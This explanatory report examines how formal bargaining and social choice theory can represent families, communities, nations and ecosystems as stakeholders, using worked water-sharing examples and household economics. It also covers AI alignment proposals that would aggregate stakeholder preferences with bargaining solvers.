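# Representing Families, Communities, Nations and Ecosystems in Formal Bargaining

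## What is a formal bargaining process, and why do groups fit it badly?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. The textbook case is a buyer and a seller haggling over a house, but the theory also covers countries sharing a river. The theorist writes down who the parties are, works out what each would get under every possible deal, and looks for a rule that picks out one deal as reasonable. The mathematics doesn't require the parties to be individuals, and economists have long treated firms, households and states as parties. But families, communities, nations and ecosystems fit awkwardly, because they contain one another, share members and often have no clear boundaries.

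In this report, a stakeholder is any party whose interests the process should count, whether or not that party can act or speak. A group is a stakeholder whose members may be stakeholders themselves.

### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem has three parts, which Treutlein (2023) labels N, F and d in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Treutlein uses the theory to ask how agents that can never meet might still settle on a compromise. N is the list of parties. F, the feasible set, contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach by agreeing, where a utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a party. The disagreement point, d, is what each party receives if they fail to agree, which happens if even one party refuses.

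Suppose four people, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, have to divide 120 units of river water a year. Each person's utility equals the water they receive, so ten extra units always add ten to it. F is the set of all ways to hand out 120 units or fewer. Nobody gets any water without an agreement, so d is zero for all four.

Some of those outcomes are wasteful. If the four hand out only 100 units, 20 stay in the river, and somebody could have had them without leaving anyone else on the list worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes without this kind of waste, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Here it contains every division that uses all 120 units, including the one that gives Dan everything, so avoiding waste does little to determine who gets what. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes F and d and returns exactly one outcome.

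Theorists usually also want F to be convex, which roughly means that any point between two reachable outcomes is reachable too. Dividing water already meets this condition, but choosing between two dam sites doesn't, so theorists usually let the parties agree on a lottery between the sites and use expected utilities.

### The Nash solution and its axioms

John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. It selects the feasible outcome that gives the largest product when the parties' gains over the disagreement point are multiplied together. With the water, each person's gain is the number of units they receive. Thirty each gives 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000. A split of 40, 30, 30 and 20 gives 720,000, and 60, 20, 20 and 20 gives 480,000. Any split that leaves one person with nothing gives zero. For a fixed total, the product is largest when the shares are equal, so the Nash solution is 30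 units each.

Nash justified multiplying the gains by starting from four conditions, or axioms, and proving that only this rule meets them all. One, efficiency, requires the chosen outcome to lie on the Pareto frontier. Another, symmetry, requires the parties to get equal gains if swapping them around leaves the problem unchanged. These two conditions are enough to divide the water without any multiplication. The four people use all 120 units, and because their positions are interchangeable, each gets 30.

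The remaining axioms matter in lopsided cases. Scale invariance means that the outcome doesn't depend on the units in which a party measures its utility. If Ana scores her water in half-units, her numbers double, so every product doubles and the same split wins. Using the rule therefore doesn't require comparing Ana's satisfaction with Ben's. This is attractive to anyone who wants to include a country and a person as parties to the same bargain, since nobody knows how to compare their satisfaction.

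The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the one people argue about. It says that removing other options must not change the rule's choice if the chosen option is still available. Suppose a law caps Dan at 50 units. Thirty each is still possible, so the Nash solution stays at 30 units each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Treutlein also reviews, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. The cap cuts Dan's maximum from 120 to 50, so his share falls to about 15 units while the others get about 35 each. Whether Dan should lose half his water because of a limit he was nowhere near is partly a matter of taste. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could serve as a Schelling point, an answer that separate parties can expect one another to choose without talking.

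Symmetry is the axiom that fits groups worst. It gives a village and a nation of sixty million equal gains whenever their positions in the problem are interchangeable. The usual fix is to drop symmetry and use the weighted Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains together. In the water example, maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of each party's weight times the logarithm of its share. At the best split, the last drop must add the same amount to that sum whoever gets it. That amount is proportional to the party's weight divided by its share, so the shares are proportional to the weights. If Dan has a weight of 2 and everyone else has a weight of 1, Dan gets 48 units and the others get 24 each.

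The mathematics works for any positive weights, and the axioms don't specify what the weights should be, so someone has to choose them on other grounds.

### Neighbouring theories: cooperative games and social choice

Treutlein points out that in a real negotiation, some of the parties can leave and make a deal among themselves, which the all-or-nothing setup doesn't allow. He shows that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable because a subset of the parties could all do better by leaving.

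Cooperative game theory starts from that possibility. A cooperative game specifies how much each possible set of players can obtain by acting together, and the problem is how to divide what they all obtain. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives each player the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Suppose one farmer owns a pump, two others each own a can of fuel, and the pump with at least one can raises 60 units of water. The pump owner adds nothing when she joins first, which happens in two of the six possible orders, and adds 60 in the other four, so her value is 40. Because one can is enough, each fuel owner adds 60 only when he joins after the pump owner and before the other fuel owner. That happens in one of the six orders, so his value is 10.

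If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan can draw water only when all four take part, only the last person to join adds anything. Each of them is last in a quarter of the possible orders and adds 120, so each person's Shapley value is again 30.

The groups in a cooperative game are coalitions, and a coalition is any subset of the players, formed for the occasion. A family is more durable, and some people would say it has interests of its own.

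*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes social choice theory as the mathematical study of how to aggregate differing individual preferences into collective decisions. It typically studies voting rules, which pick a winner from people's rankings or scores of the options. There is usually no disagreement point, so the result stands whether or not anyone accepts it, and a voter can lose. In a majority vote on the water, giving Ana, Ben and Carla 40 units each and Dan none would beat giving everyone 30 by three votes to one, even though the Nash rule scores the first split zero.

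Maximising total utility doesn't help Dan either. Every division of the full 120 units has the same total, so this rule doesn't favour equal shares over giving everything to Carla. Treutlein similarly objects that rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard and then maximising the sum can leave a party worse off than with no deal, which can't happen under a bargaining solution that respects the disagreement point. The two fields borrow from each other (one can treat the Nash product as a measure of social welfare and maximise it without any negotiation), but the important difference is usually whether a party has something to fall back on.

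### Nested, overlapping and nebulous groups

The standard forms of bargaining theory, cooperative game theory and social choice assume that the list of parties is settled in advance, that the parties are separate from one another, and that each has one utility function (or, in a vote, one ranking). Four thirsty individuals meet these assumptions well enough.

But some of the four also belong to groups. Ana and Ben are a household, Ben and Carla belong to a fishing cooperative, and Dan belongs to neither. The river is also an ecosystem, which includes its fish, reeds and floodplain.

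A group is nested when it lies wholly inside a larger one, as a household lies inside a town. Two groups overlap when they share some members but neither contains the other. A parents' association and a trade union branch in the same town often overlap, and the household and the cooperative do too, because Ben is in both. A group is nebulous when its existence, membership or outer limit is unclear or in dispute. For example, a developer may promise to consult "the local community" about a wind farm, but that community has no list of members. People who can see the turbines may think they belong to it, people who can only hear them may think so too, and a family that moved away last year may still feel entitled to a say. One group can fit several of these descriptions. A nation contains towns, shares citizens with other nations through dual nationality, and may have a border that its neighbour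 rejects.

Now suppose someone adds the household and the cooperative to the four people on the list, and measures each group's utility by the water its members receive. One more unit for Ben raises his own gain, the household's gain and the cooperative's gain, so it enters the Nash product three times, while a unit for Dan enters once. The rule gives Ben more weight than Dan, though nobody decided that it should, because it multiplies these overlapping gains as if they belonged to separate parties.

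The assumption of a single utility function is just as doubtful. On the measure just used, 40 units for Ana and 20 for Ben is as good for the household as the reverse, but Ana and Ben are unlikely to be indifferent between the two. A different function could favour an equal split, or favour whoever does the washing, but someone would have to choose it, and Ana and Ben might not choose the same one.

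Someone also has to choose which parties to list. One could list the household in place of Ana and Ben, but the shares change when two people bargain as one party. One could list no groups, but that isn't neutral if someone claims that the cooperative, or the nation, stands to lose something that no single member would lose. The theory doesn't help with this choice, because the list is one of its inputs.

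The river is the hardest case. It isn't clear whether it ends at the banks, the edge of the floodplain or the watershed. It can't refuse a deal, and nobody knows what its utility function would be. Yet it is the only candidate for which the 20 unused units aren't wasted. If the four people are the only parties, efficiency requires them to take all the water, but if the river is also a party, a division that leaves it nothing may not even be an option.

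### Where the question came up in practice

These problems matter beyond theory because AI safety researchers have proposed building a system around a bargaining solution. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022 by David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, describes a plan in which AI tools help people build a formal model of the world and state in its language what they want and what they want to avoid. Training then produces a range of policies, or strategies an AI system could carry out. A "bargaining solver" calculates how much each stakeholder would value each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, with some randomisation. The stakeholders then review the result and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. The plan therefore needs a list of stakeholders for both the solver and the vote, and weights for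 the vote.

Dalrymple's post contains no such list. Kolly and Segerie counted this among their main criticisms in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread. They asked who the stakeholders would be and suggested countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people from the future. They also asked how to represent and weight each one, and how to measure its gains and losses in each scenario. These groups overlap. For example, a thirty-year-old Catholic nurse at a private hospital in Lagos would fall under a country, a religion, an ethnicity, a company and a generation.

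Dalrymple wanted to express most of the safety requirements in terms of violations of Markov blankets, which are statistical boundaries between the inside of a thing and its surroundings. A human body has a fairly good boundary of this sort. It's much less clear that a fishing cooperative has one, because its members go home each evening to other groups.

Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and colleagues followed in May 2023 with a roadmap for a small prototype. They chose Nash bargaining to turn "multiple individuals' preference inputs" into a group decision. Dalrymple had already written code for two parties, with a default in which a randomly chosen party decides alone. For options that don't form a convex set, the team proposed listing the Pareto-optimal ones and then finding the best lottery over them. They called the extension beyond two parties a well-scoped technical problem. That seems right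 for separate individuals, and the water example needs only a line of arithmetic. Adding Ben's household and his cooperative is a different kind of extension, because someone must decide what those parties are before a solver can include them.

The Effective Altruism Forum question *game theory work on ai alignment with diverse ai systems* asks whether any plausible model lets AI systems, billions of individuals and millions of human groups reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, or whether anyone has proved that none exists. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* says most behavioural scientists would doubt that an AI system could align with many users at once in "complex nested hierarchies" of power and status. Neither post contains a model or an impossibility proof.

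The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, put £59 million behind a programme that grew out of Dalrymple's plan. In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on the social side. Its open problems included which "social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, preferences and tolerance for risk.

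ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists six teams. Their projects include AI that follows the law, privacy-preserving verification and tools for public deliberation, but none has bargaining in its title. The closest match is Markus Brill's "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", which takes a social choice approach. Brill also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), which presents a theory of collective consent. The theory is about which options a society should permit at all, and leaves the choice among the permitted ones for later. Its model starts with a finite set of voters, each with one utility function and a threshold above which an option is acceptable.

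Their protection for minorities is the part most relevant to groups. A coalition can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer a large enough part of the available options to it. How large that part must be depends on the coalition's share of the voters. A coalition with a quarter of the voters must prefer more than three quarters of the options. If the options are all the possible divisions of the full 120 units, Dan alone can block any division that he finds unacceptable and that gives him less than about 11 units. That's far less than the 30 he gets from the Nash solution, but much better than what a majority vote would leave him.

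This framework can handle overlapping groups because a coalition is only a set of voters. Ben can help Ana block one option and help Carla block another, and no one has to decide which group he really belongs to. But the cooperative gets only the protection its members' numbers entitle them to, and the river gets none because it has no vote.

Other recent work on AI and social choice also starts with a given set of people. Halpern and colleagues survey methods for training language models on human judgments, and their notation includes the population whose judgments count from the first definition. Some of the methods they describe sort those people into clusters, by demographics or by patterns of preference, and learn a separate scoring function for each cluster. These methods come closer to representing groups, but a researcher defines the clusters, and the members may not recognise themselves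 in them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) likewise asks how an AI model should combine the preferences of "many individuals". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting populations by size and weighting them equally express different moral priorities, so predictive accuracy can't settle which to use.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, come closest to listing real groups. They treat an AI system as a voting rule applied to stakeholders' stated preferences, and their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on what to study. Its stakeholders are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions. A lecturer with a teenage child could be represented twice, through an institution and a parents' association,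 while a pupil without an active parent might not be represented at all. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that all stakeholders should be treated equally here, since the system affects some more than others. They also accept that finding and empowering marginalised stakeholders takes institutional work that their formal framework can't replace. They leave the weights to "meta-governance", such as a deliberative council with expert advice, but someone would have to choose the council's members.

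## Can a family or a nation be treated as one bargainer with one utility function?

Anyone who lists Ana and Ben's household as a single party has to give it a utility function. Economists have long faced the same problem, because few surveys record who in a household eats the food or wears the clothes. Their usual answer was the unitary model, which treats the household as one decision-maker. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, describe its central assumption as a single household utility function that stays the same when prices and incomes change. They also give the objection that only individuals have preferences, so anyone who uses a household utility function should be able to derive it from the members' own.

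### When many people behave like one

Paul Samuelson studied this problem in 1956, mainly for countries. According to Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, Samuelson found two cases in which a country shops as if it were one rational person. In the first, all citizens have the same tastes and divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, so moving income from one citizen to another changes who buys things but not what the country buys. In the second, the government has a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by how well off each citizen is, and it redistributes income after every price change to maximise that function. Samuelson mentioned only in passing that the same mathematics applies to husbands and wives.

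Gary Becker proposed a mechanism that might make a family behave as if it had one utility function. Suppose a father always splits the family's money evenly between two selfish children. The son can do something that costs him £10 and brings his sister £30. This leaves the family with £20 more and each child with £10 more, so the son does it out of self-interest. Becker concluded that even a selfish child will act to maximise the family's income if a caring parent shares it out afterwards, a result known as the rotten kid theorem.

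Becker's rotten kid theorem needs stronger assumptions than he first gave. Suppose the son could earn £30 by giving up a morning in bed that he values at £20. If his father still splits the family's money evenly, the son gains only £15 by working, so he stays in bed and the family forgoes a net gain of £10. Chiappori and Mazzocco report that Theodore Bergstrom found the missing condition in 1989, which is that utility must be transferable. Here that roughly means that an extra pound adds the same amount to each child's utility, however rich or tired that child is. A caring father would then compensate the son in cash for the lost morning.

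Even without a benevolent father, a household that reaches efficient agreements will behave as the unitary model predicts if utility is transferable at all prices and incomes, because it will maximise the unweighted sum of its members' utilities. The river example meets the transferability condition, since every unit of water adds one to somebody's utility. Total water is therefore a reasonable utility function for Ana and Ben's household when it deals with outsiders.

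### Does it matter who gets the money?

The unitary model makes a testable prediction, which economists call income pooling. If a household maximises one utility function, what it buys should depend on its total income but not on which member receives the money. This matters for programmes such as Oportunidades in Mexico and Bolsa Família in Brazil, which pay cash to poor families whose children attend school. If families pool their income, paying mothers instead of fathers won't change what the families buy.

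Some early evidence suggested that families do not pool their income. Pollak describes a 1990 study in which Duncan Thomas found that Brazilian children were healthier when their mothers controlled more of the family's unearned income. But a defender of the unitary model could reply that unusually capable mothers may both hold more money and raise healthier children. A better test would move money between spouses for reasons unrelated to either spouse.

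Britain ran something close to that test in the late 1970s. Support for families with children had come through the income tax, which in effect gave the money to the main earner, usually the father. The government replaced it with a payment to mothers, and every family with children qualified whatever its income. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compares family spending in 1973–76, before the change, with spending in 1980–90. Its data come from the Family Expenditure Survey, which records men's, women's and children's clothing separately and so gives a rough measure of who benefited from the household's spending. With total family expenditure held constant, spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's. Pollak calls both increases substantial and statistically significant.

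Lundberg and colleagues found no change in spending on tobacco or alcohol. According to Pollak, Ward-Batts (2002) later used more detailed data and found a substantial fall in spending on pipe tobacco and cigars, which mostly men smoked. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, as one would expect if the benefit was the cause.

Pollak is not a neutral judge of his own study, but he has a point when he calls it the most convincing test of pooling at the time. The reform gave extra money to all mothers, so the result can't be explained by some mothers being more capable than others. The study's main weakness is that the reform changed the rules for the whole country at once, and much else changed in Britain between the mid-1970s and the 1980s.

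Chiappori and Mazzocco say that tests generally reject income pooling, which is consistent with the British result. They also describe a study by Boone and colleagues (2014) that rejected the unitary model for couples with two or three children but could not reject it for couples with one. So some households may behave almost like one person, but it isn't safe to assume that a given household does.

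### The collective model

Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative in 1988, which economists call the collective model. It assumes that the members have separate utility functions and reach an efficient outcome, but it doesn't specify how they bargain. When the range of possible outcomes is convex, an efficient outcome for Ana and Ben is one that maximises

weight of Ana × utility of Ana + weight of Ben × utility of Ben

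for some pair of weights. These Pareto weights show how much each person's utility counts in the household's decisions. If the weights never changed, this would be a single utility function. In the collective model, they can depend on things like wages, savings and what the law gives each spouse after a divorce. A benefit paid to the mother could raise her weight, and the household would then spend more on what she wants even if its total income stayed the same.

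How much the weights move is an empirical question. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, compare three possibilities:

- Under full commitment, a couple fix their weights when they marry and keep to them for good.
- Under no commitment, they bargain afresh in each period, so this year's wages matter but last year's don't.
- Under limited commitment, they keep to the deal until one of them would be better off leaving. The weights then shift just enough to keep that person in the marriage, and the shift carries over into later years.

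Last year's pay rise should therefore affect this year's weights only under limited commitment, where it should raise the weight of the person who got it. A spouse with more weight should get more leisure, so Chiappori and colleagues tested whether earlier rises led people to work less and their partners to work more, after allowing for the other effects of wages on work. Their data cover 15 European countries from 2005 to 2019. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment in all but four countries, but couldn't reject limited commitment anywhere, except perhaps marginally in Greece. The four exceptions, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the UK, showed no significant effect of wage changes on how much couples worked.

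A test that fails to reject limited commitment does not confirm it. Still, the usual test results are a problem for a bargaining process that records a household's utility function once and keeps using it, because a function that was accurate on the wedding day might be wrong after one spouse is promoted.

Even the collective model may assume too much cooperation. *Bargaining in the Family* (Chavas, Matteazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates a model in which negotiating is costly, and finds that most agreements in its sample of Italian households were inefficient. It also cites Christopher Udry's 1996 study of Burkina Faso, which found that plots controlled by women yielded less than men's plots planted with the same crop in the same household and year. *Estimating Intra-Household Bargaining Power When Outside Options Are Endogenous* (Chavas and Klein, 2020) reports that moving some fertiliser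 from the men's plots to the women's would have raised household income by 6% on average. If everyone in a household could be better off, its behaviour doesn't maximise any positively weighted sum of its members' utilities. An outsider can still assign that household a utility function, but the function won't predict what the household will do or accept.

### From many rankings to one

Samuelson's second route to treating a country as one person relies on a social welfare function, and somebody has to get that function from the citizens. Voting is the obvious way, but it can fail with only three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to choose between a dam, a canal and a well, and they rank the options as follows:

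| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dam | Canal | Well |
| Ben | Canal | Well | Dam |
| Carla | Well | Dam | Canal |

The dam beats the canal, the canal beats the well, and the well beats the dam, each by two votes to one. No utility function can describe this group, because it would have to give the dam a higher number than the canal, the canal a higher number than the well, and the well a higher number than the dam.

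Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem in general. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Arrow also required it to follow the Pareto principle, so that an option everyone prefers ranks higher, and to rank any two options using only the members' rankings of those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always follows one person's strict preferences. (Arrow's condition about pairs of options is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it isn't the same as Nash's axiom of that name.)

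The theorem is about rules that must work for every set of rankings, so majority voting can still give a consistent group ranking when members' preferences follow certain patterns. Suppose Ana wants to leave 10 units of water in the river, Ben wants 20 and Carla wants 40, and each prefers amounts closer to their favourite. Then 20 beats every other amount in a majority vote, and majority voting ranks all the amounts consistently.

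Arrow's theorem also uses only rankings, which can show that Carla prefers the well to the dam but not how strongly. John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem uses preferences over lotteries, which contain some of this missing information. It assumes that each member and the group rank lotteries by expected utility, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and prefers one to the other whenever they all do. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights.

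Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. In a coin toss between two outcomes, each member's expected utility is the average of their utilities from the two outcomes, and the group's must be the average of its own two utilities. The same is true for other odds, with the averages weighted by probability. A function of the members' utilities that always preserves these averages must be a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant.

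The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ana measures her utility in half-units, her weight must halve to keep the group's ranking the same. Equal weights mean nothing until someone compares a unit of Ana's utility with a unit of Ben's, a comparison the Nash solution avoids. An observer can still find weights for a Nash bargain afterwards, and each party's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain. If Ana gains 40 and Ben gains 20, they have chosen as if Ben's utility counted twice as much as Ana's. But these weights depend on the outcome of the bargain, so a different set of options could produce different ones.

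One can also doubt that a group should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose Ana and Ben can have one fishing licence between them, and the household's weighted sum is the same whoever gets it. Ranking by expected utility then requires the household to be indifferent between giving it to Ana, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer. If they're right, the group cares about something that its expected utility leaves out.

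### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, which families and nations often don't. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) illustrates the problem with a couple, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one.

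Alice and Bob could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each expects a utility of 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to an even split, which would give each of them 20. But suppose the household has a single probability for red and weights Alice and Bob equally. Their utilities add up to 30 under the bet, whatever the colour, and 40 under the split, so the household chooses the split even though both members want the bet. Unequal weights don't help, because either the split or giving one person the whole cake always scores at least as high as the bet.

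The problem isn't limited to the cake example. Suppose Ana and Ben want quite different things. Harsanyi's argument implies that their household's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. To prefer every plan that they both prefer, the household must use Ana's probabilities to forecast her utility and Ben's to forecast his. But it has only one set of probabilities, so if Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the relevant events are, one of them must have a weight of zero. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a version of this impossibility result in 1979, and Philippe Mongin published another in 1995.

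Differences in patience cause similar trouble. Suppose each year of delay reduces the value of water by 10% for Ana and by 50% for Ben. If their household adds up their utilities with equal weights today, Ana counts about 357 times as much as Ben in its plans for ten years ahead. If it goes back to equal weights when that year comes, it will abandon the plan. To avoid this, it has to keep track of when it made the plan. This fits the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), since non-Markovian rewards depend on the past as well as the present. Real couples may have this trouble too. Chavas and Klein cite a study that found inefficient saving in Kenyan families whose partners discounted the future at different rates.

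### Can the group vote on what it believes?

A group might try to avoid the impossibility by settling its beliefs before it considers anyone's wishes. Suppose the fishing cooperative's three members, Ben, Carla and Emil, have to take a joint position on closing the river to fishing for a season. They vote on whether stocks are falling (p), whether a closed season would restore them (q), and whether both are true (p and q). They agree that the river should close only if both are true.

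| | p: stocks are falling | q: a closed season would restore them | p and q: the river should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the cooperative voted only on p and q and drew the conclusion from the results, it would support a closure that two of its three members oppose. If it voted only on the closure, it would oppose it despite having a majority for each reason in favour. Either procedure gives the cooperative a consistent position, but its stance in a negotiation over the river would depend on which questions its chair put to the vote, and the other parties might never know there had been a choice.

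### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Critch instead lets Alice and Bob keep their own beliefs. He considers a machine that makes a series of observations and acts after each one, and asks what it must do if no other policy would be better for both owners, as each of them sees it. He proves that the machine must use each owner's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner, and must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine has observed.

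Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice had given this a 90% probability and Bob 10%, so her weight is now nine times his. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all. If a second cake also looks red, and both treated the two colours as independent, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. When the owners share the same beliefs, their weights never change and the machine follows Harsanyi's weighted sum.

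So the machine shifts weight towards whoever predicts its observations better, and that person's wishes count for more along with their forecasts. Critch admits that this is a little counterintuitive, but says that two people who disagree would otherwise miss a bet they both want to make. He also shows that the machine behaves like a single agent with a strange belief: either Alice is right about how the world works and her utility function is the right one to pursue, or Bob is right about both. This is a kind of joint utility function, but it doesn't represent a view of the world that Alice and Bob share.

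It isn't obvious that a group should make every bet its members would accept. Alice and Bob both like the deal only because each thinks the other is mistaken, and one of them will end up with no cake. That may be fine for two business partners. But in a family or a nation, a bad forecast seems an odd reason for a family member's or a region's welfare to count less from then on.

Critch lists several practical gaps in his theorem. It leaves the starting weights open, so a machine that serves only Alice also meets its condition. It assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but in practice one of them may have evidence that the other hasn't seen. They may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs and wishes.

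Another difficulty is that Critch's machine keeps following the policy its owners chose in advance, even when one of them has lost a series of bets. Bob would have good reason to demand a new deal after the second red cake. The European couples whom Chiappori and colleagues studied mostly seem unable to bind themselves that firmly, and two nations sharing a machine might find it even harder if no court could hold them to the original terms.

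### When is one utility function a fair summary?

Whether a group can be treated as one bargainer with one utility function depends at least as much on the deal as on the group. A family deciding whether to accept a cleaner water supply may have one utility function for practical purposes, because its members share the water and want much the same thing. It may not have one when deciding whether to move to another city for the husband's job. Pollak describes such a move as a choice that can change each spouse's later bargaining power, so a couple may fail to agree on a move that could have left both better off.

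The income-pooling test suggests asking whether a group would accept the same deals if the same total gain went to different members. The British families changed what they bought when the money moved from father to mother, so a function of total family income would have missed that change. If who gains doesn't affect which deals a group accepts, and its members roughly agree on the facts that matter to the deal, treating the group as one party loses little accuracy in predicting what it will accept, though it can still leave out much of what is needed to judge whether the deal is fair. Chiappori and Meghir (2014) point out in *Intrahousehold Inequality* that studies of inequality that ignore how households divide their resources miss an important part of how welfare is distributed.

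Nations usually have more trouble passing this test than households, because their citizens' tastes and incomes vary more. Suppose a trade agreement saves consumers £100 million on steel and costs steelworkers £60 million in wages. If the nation's utility function adds up pounds, the nation gains £40 million and should sign. If the government reliably taxes the consumers to compensate the steelworkers, as in Samuelson's second case, both groups can gain and the single number is a fair summary. If the compensation never arrives, the nation's negotiator has agreed to a deal that the steelworkers would have refused, and the nation's utility function doesn't show their loss.

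## Does a group have interests that its members' interests do not add up to?

The steelworkers' loss belonged to individual people, and a better summary of the nation would have included it. But some philosophers think that even a perfect record of every member's gains and losses could leave out something that matters about the group.

The disagreement fits into one line:

total value = weighted sum of members' utilities + k × G

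G measures how well the group itself is doing, and k is the weight given to G. Normative individualists set k to zero because they hold that only members' interests count. They can still accept that families exist and that Ana's happiness depends on Ben's. If Ana enjoys dinner only when Ben is there, her utility already reflects that. Anyone who gives k a positive value must think that G can rise or fall while every member's utility stays the same, because otherwise G would only repeat what the sum of members' utilities already contains.

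### Goods that nobody can have alone

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1990 that some goods are irreducibly social. A language is one example. A word has a meaning only because other people use and understand it, so nobody could supply a language to one person alone. A flood wall, by contrast, protects a whole street, but each household benefits separately, and a wall around one house would protect that house just as well. Taylor also denied that a culture is just a tool for getting other things its members want, since it helps to make those things worth wanting. For example, a joke or a form of courtesy has its value within a shared way of life.

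Taylor argues convincingly that nobody can split a language into private portions. It's less clear that this leads to a separate G. A conversation takes two people, but the pleasure of it can belong entirely to those two. An individualist can accept Taylor's account of how a language comes to have value and still say that the language benefits only its speakers. Taylor's argument gives a reason to distrust crude measures of the speakers' utilities, such as what each would pay for evening classes, but it doesn't show that anyone besides the speakers loses when the language dies.

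Joseph Raz's 1986 account of collective rights doesn't need a separate term either. For Raz, a group has a right to a public good when its members' combined interests in that good are enough to impose a duty on others, although no single member's interest would be. Suppose a school that teaches in a minority language would reduce the utility of taxpayers elsewhere by 500 units in total and raise each speaker's by 2. One speaker's gain couldn't justify that loss, but the 2,000 units that a thousand speakers gain might. (Raz didn't reduce rights to arithmetic like this, but the numbers illustrate the structure of his account.) The speakers together have a right that none of them has alone, and k is still zero.

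### The clash with the Pareto principle

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, give a general argument against terms like G. They were mainly concerned with ideas of fairness, such as the view that a punishment should fit the crime. But their proof covers any rule that gives weight to something besides individuals' utilities, as a separate term for the group does.

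Suppose the 1,000 inhabitants of a valley speak a language spoken nowhere else. Their school can teach in the local language, which will preserve it, or in the national language, in which case the local one will die out. Teaching in the national language leads to better jobs, which exactly compensate each villager for losing the local language, so everyone's utility is 50 either way. A planner who gives each villager's utility a weight of 1 and adds 200 for the language's survival will score the local-language school at 50,200 and the national-language school at 50,000.

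If the national-language plan also included a small clinic worth 0.1 units to each villager, its score would rise to 50,100. The planner would still choose the old-language school. This violates the Pareto principle, because all 1,000 villagers would be better off with the national-language school and the clinic.

A smaller k doesn't solve the problem. If the language's survival adds only 20, the planner will still reject any unanimous improvement worth less than 0.02 units per person.

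The argument depends on a few premises besides the Pareto principle. The rule must give every complete description of the world a score, and it must score some pair of outcomes differently even though every individual's utility is the same in both. There must also be a good, such as money or medical care, that everyone wants more of. Finally, the rule must be continuous in that good, meaning a tiny increase in the good can't make the score jump.

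The villagers' utilities must include their feelings about the language. If they would grieve for it, the national-language plan must already make up for that grief before the clinic is considered. Readers who still find the planner's choice appealing may be thinking of people the example leaves out, such as grandchildren who would have enjoyed the old songs. An individualist can count those grandchildren's interests without treating the language as having interests of its own.

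### Four ways to reply

Someone who believes in G can reply that "everyone" includes the language community as well as the villagers, and that the clinic plan is worse for the community. The plan is then no longer better for everyone, so the Pareto principle doesn't settle the matter. This reply is consistent, but it means denying a thousand people a clinic they all want for the sake of a community that consists of them.

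The drawback can be even greater in a Nash bargain. If the community is a party, any plan that gives it no gain scores zero, however small the community's weight. So the community in effect has a veto over such plans, as long as some other plan gives every party a gain.

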